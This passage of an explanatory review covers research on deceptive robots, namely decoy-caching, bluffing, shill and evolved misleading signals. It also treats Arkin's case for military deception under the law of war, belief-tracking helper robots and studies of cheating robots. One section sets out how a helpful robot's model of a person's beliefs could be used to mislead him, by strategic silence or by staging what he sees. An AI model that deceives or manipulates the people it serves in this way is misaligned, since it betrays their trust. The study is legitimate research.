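The two rows differ only at three and four minutes. With five minutes or more, the competitor always succeeded. Shim and Arkin fitted a curve to each row and concluded that the competitor's success rose more slowly against the deceptive robot. (The two printed equations seem to be swapped, since each fits the other row's data, but the convergence rates beneath them match the conclusion.) The result is less firm than the curves make it look, since even at the three-minute limit, where the gap is widest, a difference of two thefts against five would arise by chance about one time in six. The trial suggests a delay of a minute or two on real robots but is too small to establish one.

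The competitor was also easy to fool. Its program kept no record of the sites it had found empty, so the same site could mislead it again. A competitor that recorded each empty site would have ruled out the three false ones fairly quickly. One that watched from behind an obstacle would have done even better, because the squirrel robot patrols its real caches whenever it sees no competitor.

The squirrel robot is a counterexample to the claim, made in IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the work, that a deceiver has to imagine how its target will interpret its behaviour. The robot's controller has no partner model or payoffs, and it does not predict what the competitor will conclude. It starts one routine when it detects the colour orange and ends it when orange is absent, so a competitor with its camera switched off would trigger the same routine. Shim and Arkin imagined how the target would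 interpret the behaviour when they programmed a thief that times stops and a guard that stops in the wrong places.

*Influences on the food-storing behaviour of the grey squirrel*, a thesis on the animals' social cognition, found that they adjust their behaviour flexibly when other squirrels are present. But the squirrels may simply be responding to cues they can observe, which would not require higher cognitive skills.

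### Bluffing in a mob

A second project in the laboratory was about feigned strength. Arabian babblers, birds of the Israeli desert, sometimes mob a predator, gathering around it and harassing it until it gives up. Mobbing is dangerous for a weak bird, which the predator would probably catch if it attacked. In *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis (2012) simulated what happens when weak birds join anyway.

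The starting point was the handicap principle of the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi, which holds that a signal of strength stays honest if it burdens the sender so much that a weak animal cannot send it. The biologists Johnstone and Grafen later argued that a signal can keep its meaning despite some bluffing in the population. Arkin explains in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012) that the bluffer then has to weigh the disadvantages of the false signal against the possible benefits.

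The simulation compared mobs of different sizes, with and without deceitful members, and with higher and lower penalties for bluffing. Bluffing was most beneficial when the weak members brought the mob up to the smallest size that would make the predator flee. Suppose that a predator gives up when it faces six birds. If five fit birds have gathered and a weak sixth joins them, the predator leaves and nobody discovers the bluff. If a weak bird joins only three others, the predator still attacks, and the bluffer is the most likely victim.

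In these smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate as long as the penalty for bluffing was high. When Davis and Arkin reduced the penalty, adding some deceitful members could lower the death rate even though the predator attacked. Arkin does not say how large these effects were, and he reports them mainly as outcomes for the mob. Bond and Robinson's definition requires that the bluffer gain by joining, and a lower death rate across the mob doesn't by itself show this. The bluffer's gain is clearest at the threshold, where it shares in everyone's safety.

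A bird can follow this strategy without attributing any belief to the predator. The strategy depends on the size of mob at which the predator flees, and evolution could tune a bird's behaviour to that size. A robot would need an equivalent threshold. Researchers supply it in a simulation, but on a battlefield the robot would have to estimate when an opponent would retreat. If it overestimated its own effect, it would enter a fight that it could not survive. When Arkin wrote, the laboratory was still transferring the model to physical robots.

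*Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, by Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan, describes a later simulation from the same laboratory that also uses thresholds. In it, one team of robots lures another. The target robots mill about until they see a certain number of others moving fast, and then they follow. A leader sets off towards a place that favours the deceiving team, and "shills", confederates that look exactly like the targets, hurry after it.

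When all twelve targets needed to see only one or two fast robots, the leader usually brought them to the goal alone, and shills made no significant difference. Shills helped on open ground when some targets needed to see as many as seven. There, the median share of targets reaching the goal was 0% with the leader alone, 42% with one shill and 100% with two, in ten runs each. With a large obstacle in the way, the median was zero in every condition because the shills often lost sight of the leader and the group stalled behind the obstacle.

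In theory, the leader could have started a chain reaction on its own, because one target needed to see only one fast robot before joining, two more needed to see two, and the rest needed to see more. But the chain depended on that first target joining, and it usually broke. With two shills, three robots were moving from the outset, which was enough for five of the targets to join at once. As with the babblers, the deception depended on how many were taking part. The shills followed fixed rules, and the knowledge of what would make the targets join came from Pettinati and colleagues.

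### Deception that nobody designed

In all these cases a researcher chose the false signal, or at least the rule for using it. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes robots whose signalling evolved through selection instead. Each robot had two tracks, an all-round camera and a ring that could glow blue. Groups of ten searched an arena three metres square that held one "food" object and one "poison" object. Both objects gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, when its floor sensor detected grey or black paper. A robot gained one point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

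A robot that emitted blue light near the food could help others find it, but this put the glowing robot at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Each robot's controller was a neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third switched the blue light on or off. Thirty "genes" set the strengths of the thirty connections. The first generation had random genes and could not find food. After each generation, the program made the next one by combining and mutating the genes of the successful robots. Floreano and colleagues ran this process for 500 generations of 100 colonies and repeated it 20 times under each of four conditions.

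Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and selection favoured either the best individual robots or all the members of the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, useful communication evolved and colonies gathered more food than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. When selection favoured the best colonies of clones, the robots in 12 of the 20 repetitions evolved to glow near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight they glowed near the poison, and in nearly all of those they avoided blue light.

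The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals. In all 20 repetitions, these robots tended to glow when far from the food, yet in 17 they were still attracted to blue light. The deceptive signal drew rivals away from the food, and the colonies did worse than they would have with no lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a misleading light because it had been informative at first. Early robots glowed at random, and because robots gathered at the food, more blue light came from there. Selection therefore favoured robots that approached blue. Once most robots did so, a robot gained by glowing elsewhere, since fewer competitors then crowded the food. In a separate experiment where robots could glow only at random, they evolved an attraction to blue light, which supports the first half of this account. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations,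 as expected if blue light had become an unreliable sign of food.

That decline sets this experiment apart from the hide-and-seek and squirrel studies, where the deceived robot responded to the false signal the same way every time. Here the robots' response to the light changed across generations, but no individual robot learned to distrust it.

None of these robots had a model of another mind, and they had little mind of their own. The network's only memory was a trace of recent contact with food or poison, which faded within seconds. The false signal still spread because it tended to benefit the robots that sent it. These robots therefore meet Bond and Robinson's definition more exactly than the squirrel robot, whose signal exists because two engineers thought it would work. By the traditional philosophical definition, this was not deception, because nobody intended to create a false belief.

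The robots evolved in a simulator that reproduced the physics of the real ones. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had. But the published photograph shows the robots using the honest strategy of glowing around the food, and the figures on deceptive signalling all come from the simulator.

### Arkin's case for military deception

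Arkin states in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2011) that the laboratory's Navy-funded research on deception was meant for military use. He observes that people widely accept deception in war, and cites Sun Tzu's remark that all warfare is based on deception and Machiavelli's that deceit, detestable elsewhere, is honourable in war. He described two uses to IEEE Spectrum. A robot guarding ammunition could change its patrol when an enemy appeared, to gain time until reinforcements came. A robot under threat could pretend to be able to fight when "being honest about the robot's abilities risks capture or destruction".

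The squirrel robot only weakly supports the first of these. It delayed a simple machine by a few minutes, whereas Arkin's proposal extends to human soldiers, who might remember which sites were empty or wonder why a guard had left its post. Arkin says the field is young and that a robot would need a far more sophisticated model of the mark to keep up a deception over time. This reservation matters because a supply depot has to stay hidden for longer than one encounter.

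His appeal to custom also needs a further step, because the deceptions armies have long accepted are ones that commanders plan. Doctrine treats deception this way too. Shim and Arkin quote a definition of military deception as "any planned measure" for misleading the enemy, and explain that planners begin with a "story", a detailed account of what the enemy should think in order to do what the commander wants. *Battlefield Deception*, the 1988 US Army field manual that Arkin cites, also tells planners to seek feedback on whether the enemy believes the deception. It warns that deception becomes harder as the enemy gains more channels of information. The hide-and-seek simulation had the opposite result only because its seekers never compared one sense with another.

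This doctrine easily covers a robot that goes through its false patrol on a commander's orders. But if the robot decides for itself when to mislead, and whom, it takes over part of the planning, and the long acceptance of deception in war doesn't settle whether a robot should have that role.

Arkin is less comfortable about uses outside the military. He asks how anyone could ensure that the methods stay within it, and notes that researchers had no guidelines on robotic deception. Press reactions to the hide-and-seek work ranged from a place on *Time*'s list of the 50 best inventions of 2010 to the charge that the researchers had made "a terrible, terrible mistake". Arkin says he wants to start a discussion, and he does not argue that robotic deception is ethical.

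### Ruses, perfidy and present-day decoys

International law permits most deception in war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. But the article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

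Whether the deception is lawful therefore depends on what the false belief is about. Suppose a guard robot detects enemy scouts and begins to patrol an empty shed, and the scouts attack the shed while the real ammunition sits elsewhere. The scouts are wrong about where the ammunition is, and the law of war does not protect them from that mistake. This is a lawful ruse, even if soldiers are waiting in ambush at the shed.

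Now suppose an armed robot carries a red cross and drives towards the same scouts as if to collect their wounded. They hold their fire because the law requires them to spare medical vehicles, and the robot shoots them, which is perfidy. Using the red cross only to slip past them would fall outside Article 37, because nobody would be killed, injured or captured, but it would still be unlawful because Article 38 forbids misuse of the emblem.

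Feigned damage is a less obvious case. Shim and Arkin mention the piping plover, a bird that drags a wing as if it were broken to draw predators away from its nest. A soldier who fakes a wound in order to kill commits perfidy, because the law protects the wounded. But a robot that fakes a breakdown probably doesn't commit perfidy, because an enemy may lawfully destroy a broken combat robot and so has no reason to believe the law protects it.

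The United States, whose navy paid for Arkin's research, signed the protocol but has not ratified it. It is still bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously".

The uncrewed decoys now in use are much simpler than a robot that selects its own false signal. During 2025, Ukraine's air force regularly counted imitation drones among the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launched. One common type, the Gerbera, is a cheap foam and plywood aircraft that draws fire and attention away from the armed drones. The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy flies a preprogrammed route and gives off radar signals like those of a larger aircraft. Both are ruses in the sense of Article 37. People choose the deception and anticipate how the radar crew will respond, so the aircraft does not assess whether the situation calls for deception and does not need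 a model of the crew.

This makes it fairly easy to say whose intention counts under the law. Article 37 requires an intent to betray, and for a pre-programmed decoy the relevant intent is that of the people who planned the mission. Robots like those of Floreano and colleagues would pose a harder problem. If selection or learning led a robot to imitate a protected signal because enemies held their fire when they saw it, the first deaths might occur without anyone intending to betray the enemy. A commander who learned of this behavior and sent the robot out again would have that intent.

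## Robots that model a partner's beliefs in order to cooperate

The hide-and-seek robot estimated only one of its opponent's beliefs, and the squirrel robot estimated none. Roboticists who want machines to help people have modelled beliefs in more detail. In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, Scassellati (2002) argued that a robot needs theory of mind, as well as knowledge of objects, to interact naturally with people.

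Scassellati drew on two accounts of how children acquire this ability. Alan Leslie proposed that children have separate ways of explaining mechanical events, goal-directed actions and actions based on beliefs. Simon Baron-Cohen proposed four mental modules. The first detects things that move with a purpose, the second detects eyes and where they point, the third registers that two people are attending to the same thing, and the fourth represents beliefs. These accounts suggest an order for building the abilities into a robot, and Scassellati started with the most basic. The humanoid could find faces and eyes and tell living things from objects by how they moved. Scassellati implemented only perception, so the robot kept no record of what anyone believed.

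### A robot that records what its partner missed

Devin and Alami (2016), in *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, built such a record for a robot that works through a joint task with a person. The two follow a shared plan, a list of actions with links that fix their order. Some actions belong to the robot, some to the person, and some to whichever of them is free. For each person, the robot stores an estimate of:

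- the goal the person is pursuing
- the goal the person thinks the robot is pursuing
- the state of the plan as the person understands it, meaning which actions are finished, under way, due next or due later
- the state of the world as the person understands it

The robot keeps its own version of the plan and the world in the same format as its model of the partner's beliefs, so it can compare the two entry by entry.

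The robot updates its model of the person's beliefs according to what the person can see. If the person can see whoever is acting, the robot assumes they know about the action. If they missed the action but knew it was due and can now see its result, the robot assumes they work out what happened. Some facts can't be seen, however. An opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, so a person learns that it is full only by watching someone fill it or by being told.

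The robot speaks about a difference between the two records only if the person does not know that the goal has been reached or abandoned, does not realise that it is their turn, is about to do something the plan does not call for, or does not expect an action the robot is about to take. When the problem concerns the person's own next action, the robot looks for the cause. It checks first whether the person is wrong about the outcome of an earlier action, then whether they have a mistaken belief about the world, because telling them about an action often corrects the belief as well.

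The record can also be wrong. If it shows that a person knows it is their turn, but they do nothing even though they are free to act, the robot first treats the record as possibly mistaken and asks them to act. If they still do nothing, it treats the action as failed and makes a new plan that doesn't depend on it.

In Devin and Alami's main example, a person and a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, have to clear books off a table, let the robot sweep it, and then put the books back. The person moves one book and leaves the room. The robot waits, then moves the last book itself and sweeps. When the person returns, the robot does not mention the books, because the person can see them on the shelves. But sweeping leaves no visible trace in this set-up, and the person will not put their book back without knowing that the table has been swept, so the robot tells them.

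For the evaluation, Devin and Alami simulated both this task and an inventory task, in which the partners scan coloured objects and drop them into boxes. A simulated person left at a random moment and came back at another. Over 100 runs, they counted how many facts the robot told the person and compared their rule with two simpler ones:

| When the robot speaks | Facts told, table task | Facts told, inventory task |
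|---|---|---|
| Only when the person needs the fact | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| After every action the person missed | 2.14 | 2.61 |
| After every action of its own | 3.72 | 10.0 |

The robot that modeled its partner's beliefs spoke 56% less in one task and 84% less in the other than the robot that reported every missed action. In the table task, the average number of facts it told the person, with a standard deviation of 0.24, would result if it told one fact in 94 runs and none in the other six.

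The count measures only how much the robot said, so a robot that never spoke would have received the best possible score, zero. To show that the silences were harmless, Devin and Alami would also have needed to report how often the person made a mistake or got stuck. The robot also records anyone who is present and looking as having noticed and understood what happens. When people's attention wanders, the record would credit them with knowledge they lack.

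### One record, three behaviours

*MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for the software that controls robots, includes a household version of the false-belief task. David puts a mug on the kitchen table and leaves. Mia comes in, moves the mug to the dishwasher and leaves too. When David returns and looks around, the robot should work out that he still thinks the mug is on the table, fetch it from the dishwasher and hand it to him.

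One change makes the example cleaner, since David could see at once that the table was empty. Suppose that he left the mug in a closed cupboard. The robot's record then has two entries: the mug is in the dishwasher, and David believes it is in the cupboard. What the robot should do depends on its goal and on what David is trying to do:

| Robot's goal | David's activity | Robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
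| Help David | He is looking for the mug | It fetches the mug from the dishwasher (correction) |
| Help David | He picks up a newspaper and leaves | It does nothing (harmless silence) |
| Help Mia, who has bet David that he can't find the mug in a minute | He asks where the mug is | It points to the cupboard (deception) |

The record is the same in every row. Mia's bet creates the kind of conflict of interest in which a robot should deceive, according to Wagner and Arkin's test, but the bet doesn't change what the robot knows about David.

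The robot could also help Mia by keeping quiet, since David would go to the cupboard anyway. An onlooker could not tell this silence from the harmless one. It is not obviously deception in Bond and Robinson's sense, because the robot has communicated nothing. But the better a robot like Devin and Alami's does its job, the more people can infer from its silence. If David has lived for months with a robot that speaks up whenever he is about to make a mistake, he will have learned that silence means all is well, and the robot can then mislead him by saying nothing.

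Planting a new false belief is harder, but the update rules already provide most of what a program needs. They predict what David will conclude from each thing he sees, so the program can use them to search for an action that would leave him with the intended belief. If Mia had hidden the mug under the sink, the robot could let David see it closing the dishwasher, so that he would think the mug was in there.

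Devin and Alami's program would need one important change before it could deceive well, because it assumes that anyone who can see the robot knows its goal. It therefore cannot represent David's belief that the robot is on his side when it is working for Mia, the mistake that leads him to trust the pointing arm.

### Tests with physical robots

In a real kitchen, the robot also has to get David to believe it. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (*Can You Handle The Truth?*, 2025) tested this with 98 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child. Each person watched an experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The person then came back and asked the robot for the balls in a set order, and the robot pointed to the boxes.

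The robot tracked false beliefs explicitly. Its program was a Bayesian network with seven variables, including the actual order of the balls, the order the person believed they were in, and the person's belief after a correction. The actual and believed orders could each take six values, one for each arrangement of three balls. The person's starting belief was the arrangement they had seen, so the program did not have to infer it from behaviour.

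For 50 participants, the robot pointed out any mistake it detected. For the other 48, it went along with whatever they believed. Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how warm and competent they found it. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so it may have missed a small effect. The 8 who accepted the correction rated the robot as more morally trustworthy than the 42 who rejected it. They may have been more willing to trust the robot from the start, since people who believed it often mentioned a general faith in technology.

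Some participants said the correction made them "surprised and suspicious". Others said they trusted the experimenter more than the robot, even though the experimenter had moved the balls.

For most of these people, an accurate model of their false belief was not enough to change it. A deceiver would face the same resistance if its lie contradicted what someone had seen, but less if the lie agreed with a mistake the person had already made, such as telling David to look in the cupboard. Hellou and colleagues did not test lies, but participants rated the robot that did not correct their mistakes about as highly as the one that told them the truth.

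Many of the same researchers got a more encouraging result online. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 people directed a simulated robot that was tidying away a ball and a teddy bear. Fog covered the scene and the toys changed places. The robot that took account of both the person's beliefs and their wishes seemed more transparent and caused fewer misunderstandings. The robots in the two studies differed in behavior as well as body. The simulated robot went to the spot, found the wrong toy and asked what to do next, whereas Pepper asked people to take its word over their own memory.

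*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting beliefs without keeping a full model of the person. The researchers ran experiments on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments, and on a simulated copy of it. When the user asks, for example, why the arm cannot grasp "the greenish cup", a language model searches the robot's records for the mismatch. It checks whether the records include that kind of object at all, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located a green cup in the room, and whether another step has to come first.

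The robot explains what it finds, and the user can disagree. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the program overwrites the entry. The program infers the user's expectations from their question and does not track their beliefs over time. Often the false belief is the robot's. A user can also deceive the robot by lying about the drawer, which puts a false entry in its model of the world.

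Many other collaborative robots track only what a person intends to do. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), which included a user study with ten people, describes a system of this kind. Such a system could predict that David is heading for the cupboard, but without a record of where he thinks the mug is, it could not tell that he is wrong about the mug's location.

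### Does a robot need to infer beliefs?

Jung, who criticises the use of mind-reading as a foundation for social robots, argues that work like this assumes that meaning originates in hidden mental states and is then expressed in behaviour, that understanding people requires inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to infer them. The false-belief task helped entrench these assumptions because the child watches the story without taking part. Jung expects robots built this way to plateau in the social situations they can handle.

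Jung instead proposes that robots use each action to test an interpretation of the situation, then see how the person responds and repair any misunderstanding. A robot could offer David the mug and see whether he reaches for it, without first calculating where he thinks it is.

The Pepper experiment gives this argument some support. The robot modelled the person's belief correctly, but the exchange still failed when the person answered back. Several participants said that the robot could have persuaded them by explaining what might have happened to the balls, which is the kind of repair Jung has in mind. Besch and colleagues' arm, which settles disagreements by talking them through, is closer to Jung's proposal. Even Devin and Alami's robot resorts to asking when its record fails to predict what the person does.

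The best reply to Jung is that a robot relying on the interaction alone may learn of a false belief too late. David's false belief comes from something he missed while he was out, and nothing in his behaviour reveals it until he opens the cupboard, so such a robot would not notice it before then. With a mug, the delay wastes a few seconds. Hellou and colleagues give the example of a cook who reaches for what should be the sugar container, unaware that a flatmate has misplaced the containers and this one holds salt. The robot has to speak before the cook pours, and to do that it needs some record of what the cook did and did not see.

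*Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019), a review of robot designs, describes tracking beliefs as essential for successful interaction between people and robots. That claim is too strong, since many interactions, such as handing over a tool in plain view, involve no false beliefs.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents in simulated homes, where an agent had to stay silent until a false belief or an unstated goal was blocking someone. The paper's own program keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. It completed 14.36% of the tasks, but none when the table of beliefs was removed. GPT-5.4, the best of the general-purpose models tested, completed 3.80%. Most of these models hardly ever intervened, and one got a perfect score for appropriate silence because it stayed silent in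 every episode.

The drop to zero shows that an explicit record of beliefs helps in this design, but not that every helpful robot needs one. The rest of the program checks the belief table before it acts, so removing the table would badly impair the program whether or not the task required one. GPT-5.4 also completed some tasks without such a table.

Jung could answer that a robot might learn when to warn a cook from long experience of kitchens, without keeping a table of beliefs. But if it warned only cooks who had been out of the room, it would have to track in some way who had been out. Jung might not call that a belief record, though it would serve the same purpose. The disagreement is then mostly about where researchers should put their effort.

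If Jung is right about social behaviour in general, a robot could learn to deceive without representing beliefs, by trying out a feint, watching how people respond and keeping what works. Floreano and colleagues' robots developed their misleading lights in a comparable way, although through selection over many generations. However, a robot that learns like this needs practice, and the people it practises on may learn to recognise its feints.

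The case for tracking beliefs is strongest when a deception has to work the first time, on someone who has seen some events and missed others. Pointing to the cupboard fools David because he was out of the room when Mia moved the mug, but it would not fool Mia. To try the trick only on David, without having practised on either of them, a robot would have to keep track of who saw what. Deception fitted to one person's knowledge therefore needs at least this part of a theory of mind.

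This also limits what an engineer can learn by searching a robot's software for a table of its partner's beliefs. A helpful robot may have the same table as a deceptive one, and a robot may have learned to deceive by trial and error without such a table.

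## The robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors

A person playing against a robot cannot look up its beliefs in its software, so they have to judge its intentions from what it does. Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati (2010) studied such judgements in *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*, in which university students played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot named Nico. Both players form a hand shape at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so a player who saw the other's hand before choosing would never lose.

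Each of the students (73, according to Esposito and colleagues) met one of three versions of Nico. The honest version followed the rules and announced every result correctly. The "verbal cheat" version sometimes lost a round and declared itself the winner. The "action cheat" version sometimes looked at the student's hand and then changed its own to the shape that won. Short and colleagues decided in advance how Nico would cheat, so they were testing how the students reacted, not whether a robot could devise ways to cheat.

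Neither trick was likely to fool anyone, because both hands were in plain view. Such blatant cheating is closer to open rule-breaking than to successful deception, but people's reactions to it help show when they treat a robot's falsehood as intentional.

Students who saw Nico change its hand usually called this cheating, and described the robot as wanting to win and acting on that desire. Those who heard Nico announce a false result more often blamed a mistake, a misclassified gesture or poor programming. Students found both cheating versions more engaging than the honest one, but they judged Nico's character more harshly when it changed its hand.

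### What the verbs can show

After the game, the researchers asked the students whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual, and counted the active and passive verbs in their descriptions. They reasoned that people use active verbs for things that act on purpose, and passive verbs for things that merely exist or are acted on. For example, "Nico changed its hand to beat me" would describe a deliberate act by the robot, while "Nico was badly programmed" would describe something done to it. Students in the action-cheat group used a higher ratio of active to passive verbs than those in the other two groups.

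This ratio is weak evidence that the students attributed intentions to Nico. People use active verbs for anything that moves or fails, as in "the printer jammed." A student could also use the active voice to deny intent ("it made a mistake") or the passive to allege it ("I was cheated"). Finally, the action-cheat robot made one more movement than the others, and describing it required a verb, so the ratio could have risen even among students who thought a motor had slipped.

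The students' use of the word "cheating" is better evidence, because the word normally implies intent. But some may have meant it loosely, as people do when they say a vending machine robbed them.

In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) treat another of the 2010 measures, the number of words students spoke to Nico, as a sign that people saw the robot as an agent, something that makes things happen intentionally. But players would have just as much reason to speak up if they thought the robot had misread a hand.

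### Why the changed hand looked deliberate

A fault could have caused either cheat. When Nico shows rock and the student shows paper, Nico loses. A camera fault could make Nico register the paper as rock and announce a tie, or register it as scissors and announce a win. A motor fault could change Nico's rock to paper, for a tie, or to scissors, for a win. If both outcomes are equally likely, two faults of either kind will both give Nico the win one time in four. The pattern of results was therefore about equally suspicious in the two conditions, so something else must explain why students judged them so differently.

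Visibility is only part of the explanation. The students could see that the announcement was false, but not how Nico had arrived at it. People know that machines mishear words and misread images, and a wrong announcement resembles those errors. A switch to the winning shape is harder to explain as such an error, because the robot normally has to read the student's hand correctly to choose it.

Timing may also have mattered. Nico always announced a result at the end of a round, so the verbal cheat changed only the content of an announcement the student expected. The action cheat added a movement that an honest player has no reason to make once both hands are out. Nico made it just after the student's hand came into view, so it looked like a response.

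The two cheats therefore differed in more than whether the robot used its hand or its voice. A fairer comparison would include a robot that said, "You have paper and I have rock, so I win," because its player could not blame the camera. If players still called this a mistake more often than they called the changed hand one, there would be a stronger case that cheating with the body has a special effect.

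In other experiments, people sometimes excused a false spoken result. Vázquez and colleagues built a robot referee for a whack-a-mole game (*A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, 2011). To even out the scores, the robot sometimes awarded a round to whoever had lost most often among the players who had responded quickly enough. The 24 students who played could not easily check its decisions, and many could not tell whether it was being honest. More suspicious players tended to agree more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning.

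People gave a humanoid called Robovie less benefit of the doubt. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, it misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, so they lost a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable for lying. People have more reason to challenge a robot over a lost prize than over a lost round of a children's game, so the stakes may matter as much as whether the robot cheats with its hand or its voice.

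### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati (2015) went back to the changed hand in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, and varied whom it helped. The robot changed its shape in one of four ways:

| The robot was | It changed its hand to | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| losing | win | the robot |
| losing | tie | the robot, by less |
| winning | tie | the player, by less |
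| winning | lose | the player |

Players were more likely to regard the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, both during the game and afterwards. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 2010 experiment, because the robot made an extra movement in all four conditions. Surprise is also a poor explanation, since a robot that gives up a win is at least as surprising as one that cheats to win.

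Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a "cheating detector", a mental mechanism that evolved to protect them from exploitation and that a robot can set off. Yasuda and colleagues point out that a more general negativity bias could produce the same result, because people tend to blame bad outcomes on an outside agent, and losing to a cheat is a bad outcome. The second row of the table is awkward for both accounts because a robot that turns a loss into a tie also takes a win away from the player, so both would predict some effect there, though perhaps a smaller one. The ranking of cheating to win above the other three conditions doesn't show whether there was such an effect.

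Yasuda and colleagues tested a third explanation, that people see an agent in any robot that breaks a social norm. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a NAO robot that a hidden operator controlled. The robot played the first ten and last ten rounds normally. The first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, it changed its hand to win, swore or insulted the player, depending on the condition. In the control condition, it said that it needed to stretch its hand and did so.

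Players reacted emotionally to all three violations. The swearing and the insults mostly amused them, while the cheating more often caused anger, confusion or surprise. Players who met the cheating robot spoke on average 35% of their words during the two rounds in which it cheated. The equivalent figures were 15% for the insulting robot, 10% for the swearing robot and 6.5% for the stretching robot. Two rounds are 6.7% of a thirty-round game, so the stretching prompted no extra talk.

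Afterwards, two coders read the players' written descriptions and decided whether each player had described the robot as an agent. The published test statistics imply that 15 or 16 of the 20 players described the cheating robot this way, but only 4 or 5 of 20 did for the stretching one. The swearing and insulting robots came in between, with somewhere between 7 and 13 players each.

Yasuda and colleagues conclude that only cheating creates a significantly stronger lasting impression of agency, but cheating differed significantly only from stretching, not from the other two violations. With 20 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The coding may also have favoured cheating. The coders were not told which robot a player had met, but an answer such as "The robot rigged the game in his own favor" reveals it. People can report that a robot swore without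 mentioning a motive, but the ordinary words for what the cheating robot did, such as "rigged" and "cheated", imply one.

Few players described the stretching robot as an agent, even though it made an unexpected hand movement and claimed a bodily need. An unexpected movement is therefore not enough to make players describe a robot as an agent, at least when the robot gives a harmless reason for it.

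The timing of a robot's cheating may also affect what people say about it later. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a study with 40 participants, a robot acted unfairly either early or late in an interaction, and the timing affected how fair people judged it to be. Yasuda and colleagues' players had at least ten honest rounds between the last cheat and the questionnaire. Most still described the robot as an agent, so that impression was not just momentary annoyance. But they might have judged the robot's fairness differently if it had cheated in the final round.

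### When the cheat is a human

None of these experiments compared the robot with a person who did the same thing. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, made that comparison with videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. The cheat, either a man or a NAO robot, moved a ship out of the line of fire and then declared the shot a miss, which combined a bodily cheat with a spoken one. The researchers kept data from 179 people, who had watched online. Each saw one honest and one dishonest game by the same type of player and rated that player on seven-point scales:

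| Rating | Human, honest | Human, dishonest | Robot, honest | Robot, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating raised the intentionality rating by 0.79 points for the man and by 0.38 for the robot. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The honest robot already scored almost 5, reasonably enough, since a player who follows the rules also acts intentionally. This makes the scale a crude way to test whether cheating makes a robot seem to have a mind, and Ullman and colleagues suspect that the question confused some viewers. The viewers also had no stake in the game, unlike the people who played against Nico.

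Trust in the robot collapsed almost as much as trust in the man, and spoken lies can damage trust in a robot too. Cheating raised the robot's intelligence ratings and lowered the man's, a statistically significant difference. Viewers may have thought that cheating was foolish for a man but impressive for a machine. In a summary for the National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research at Yale, the researchers reported that cheating improves people's assessment of a robot's intelligence and capability. In the Battleship study the improvement was about a quarter of a point, and Ullman and colleagues suggest that it might come partly from novelty. If so, it should shrink as people get used to robots that cheat.

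### Outwitted, or only surprised?

A robot can also gain an advantage without breaking any rule, by letting its opponent underestimate it. *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (Terada and Ito, 2011) describes an experiment, first published in 2010, in which people played *Darumasan ga Koronda* with a robot. In this Japanese children's game, players creep up on someone whose back is turned and freeze when that person looks round. The robot at first moved more slowly than it could, then suddenly sped up. Danaher would class the concealed speed as hidden-state deception.

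The 20 participants rated three statements: that the robot had outwitted them, that it had moved regularly and that its motion was predictable. The burst of speed made them feel more outwitted and the robot's motion seem less predictable.

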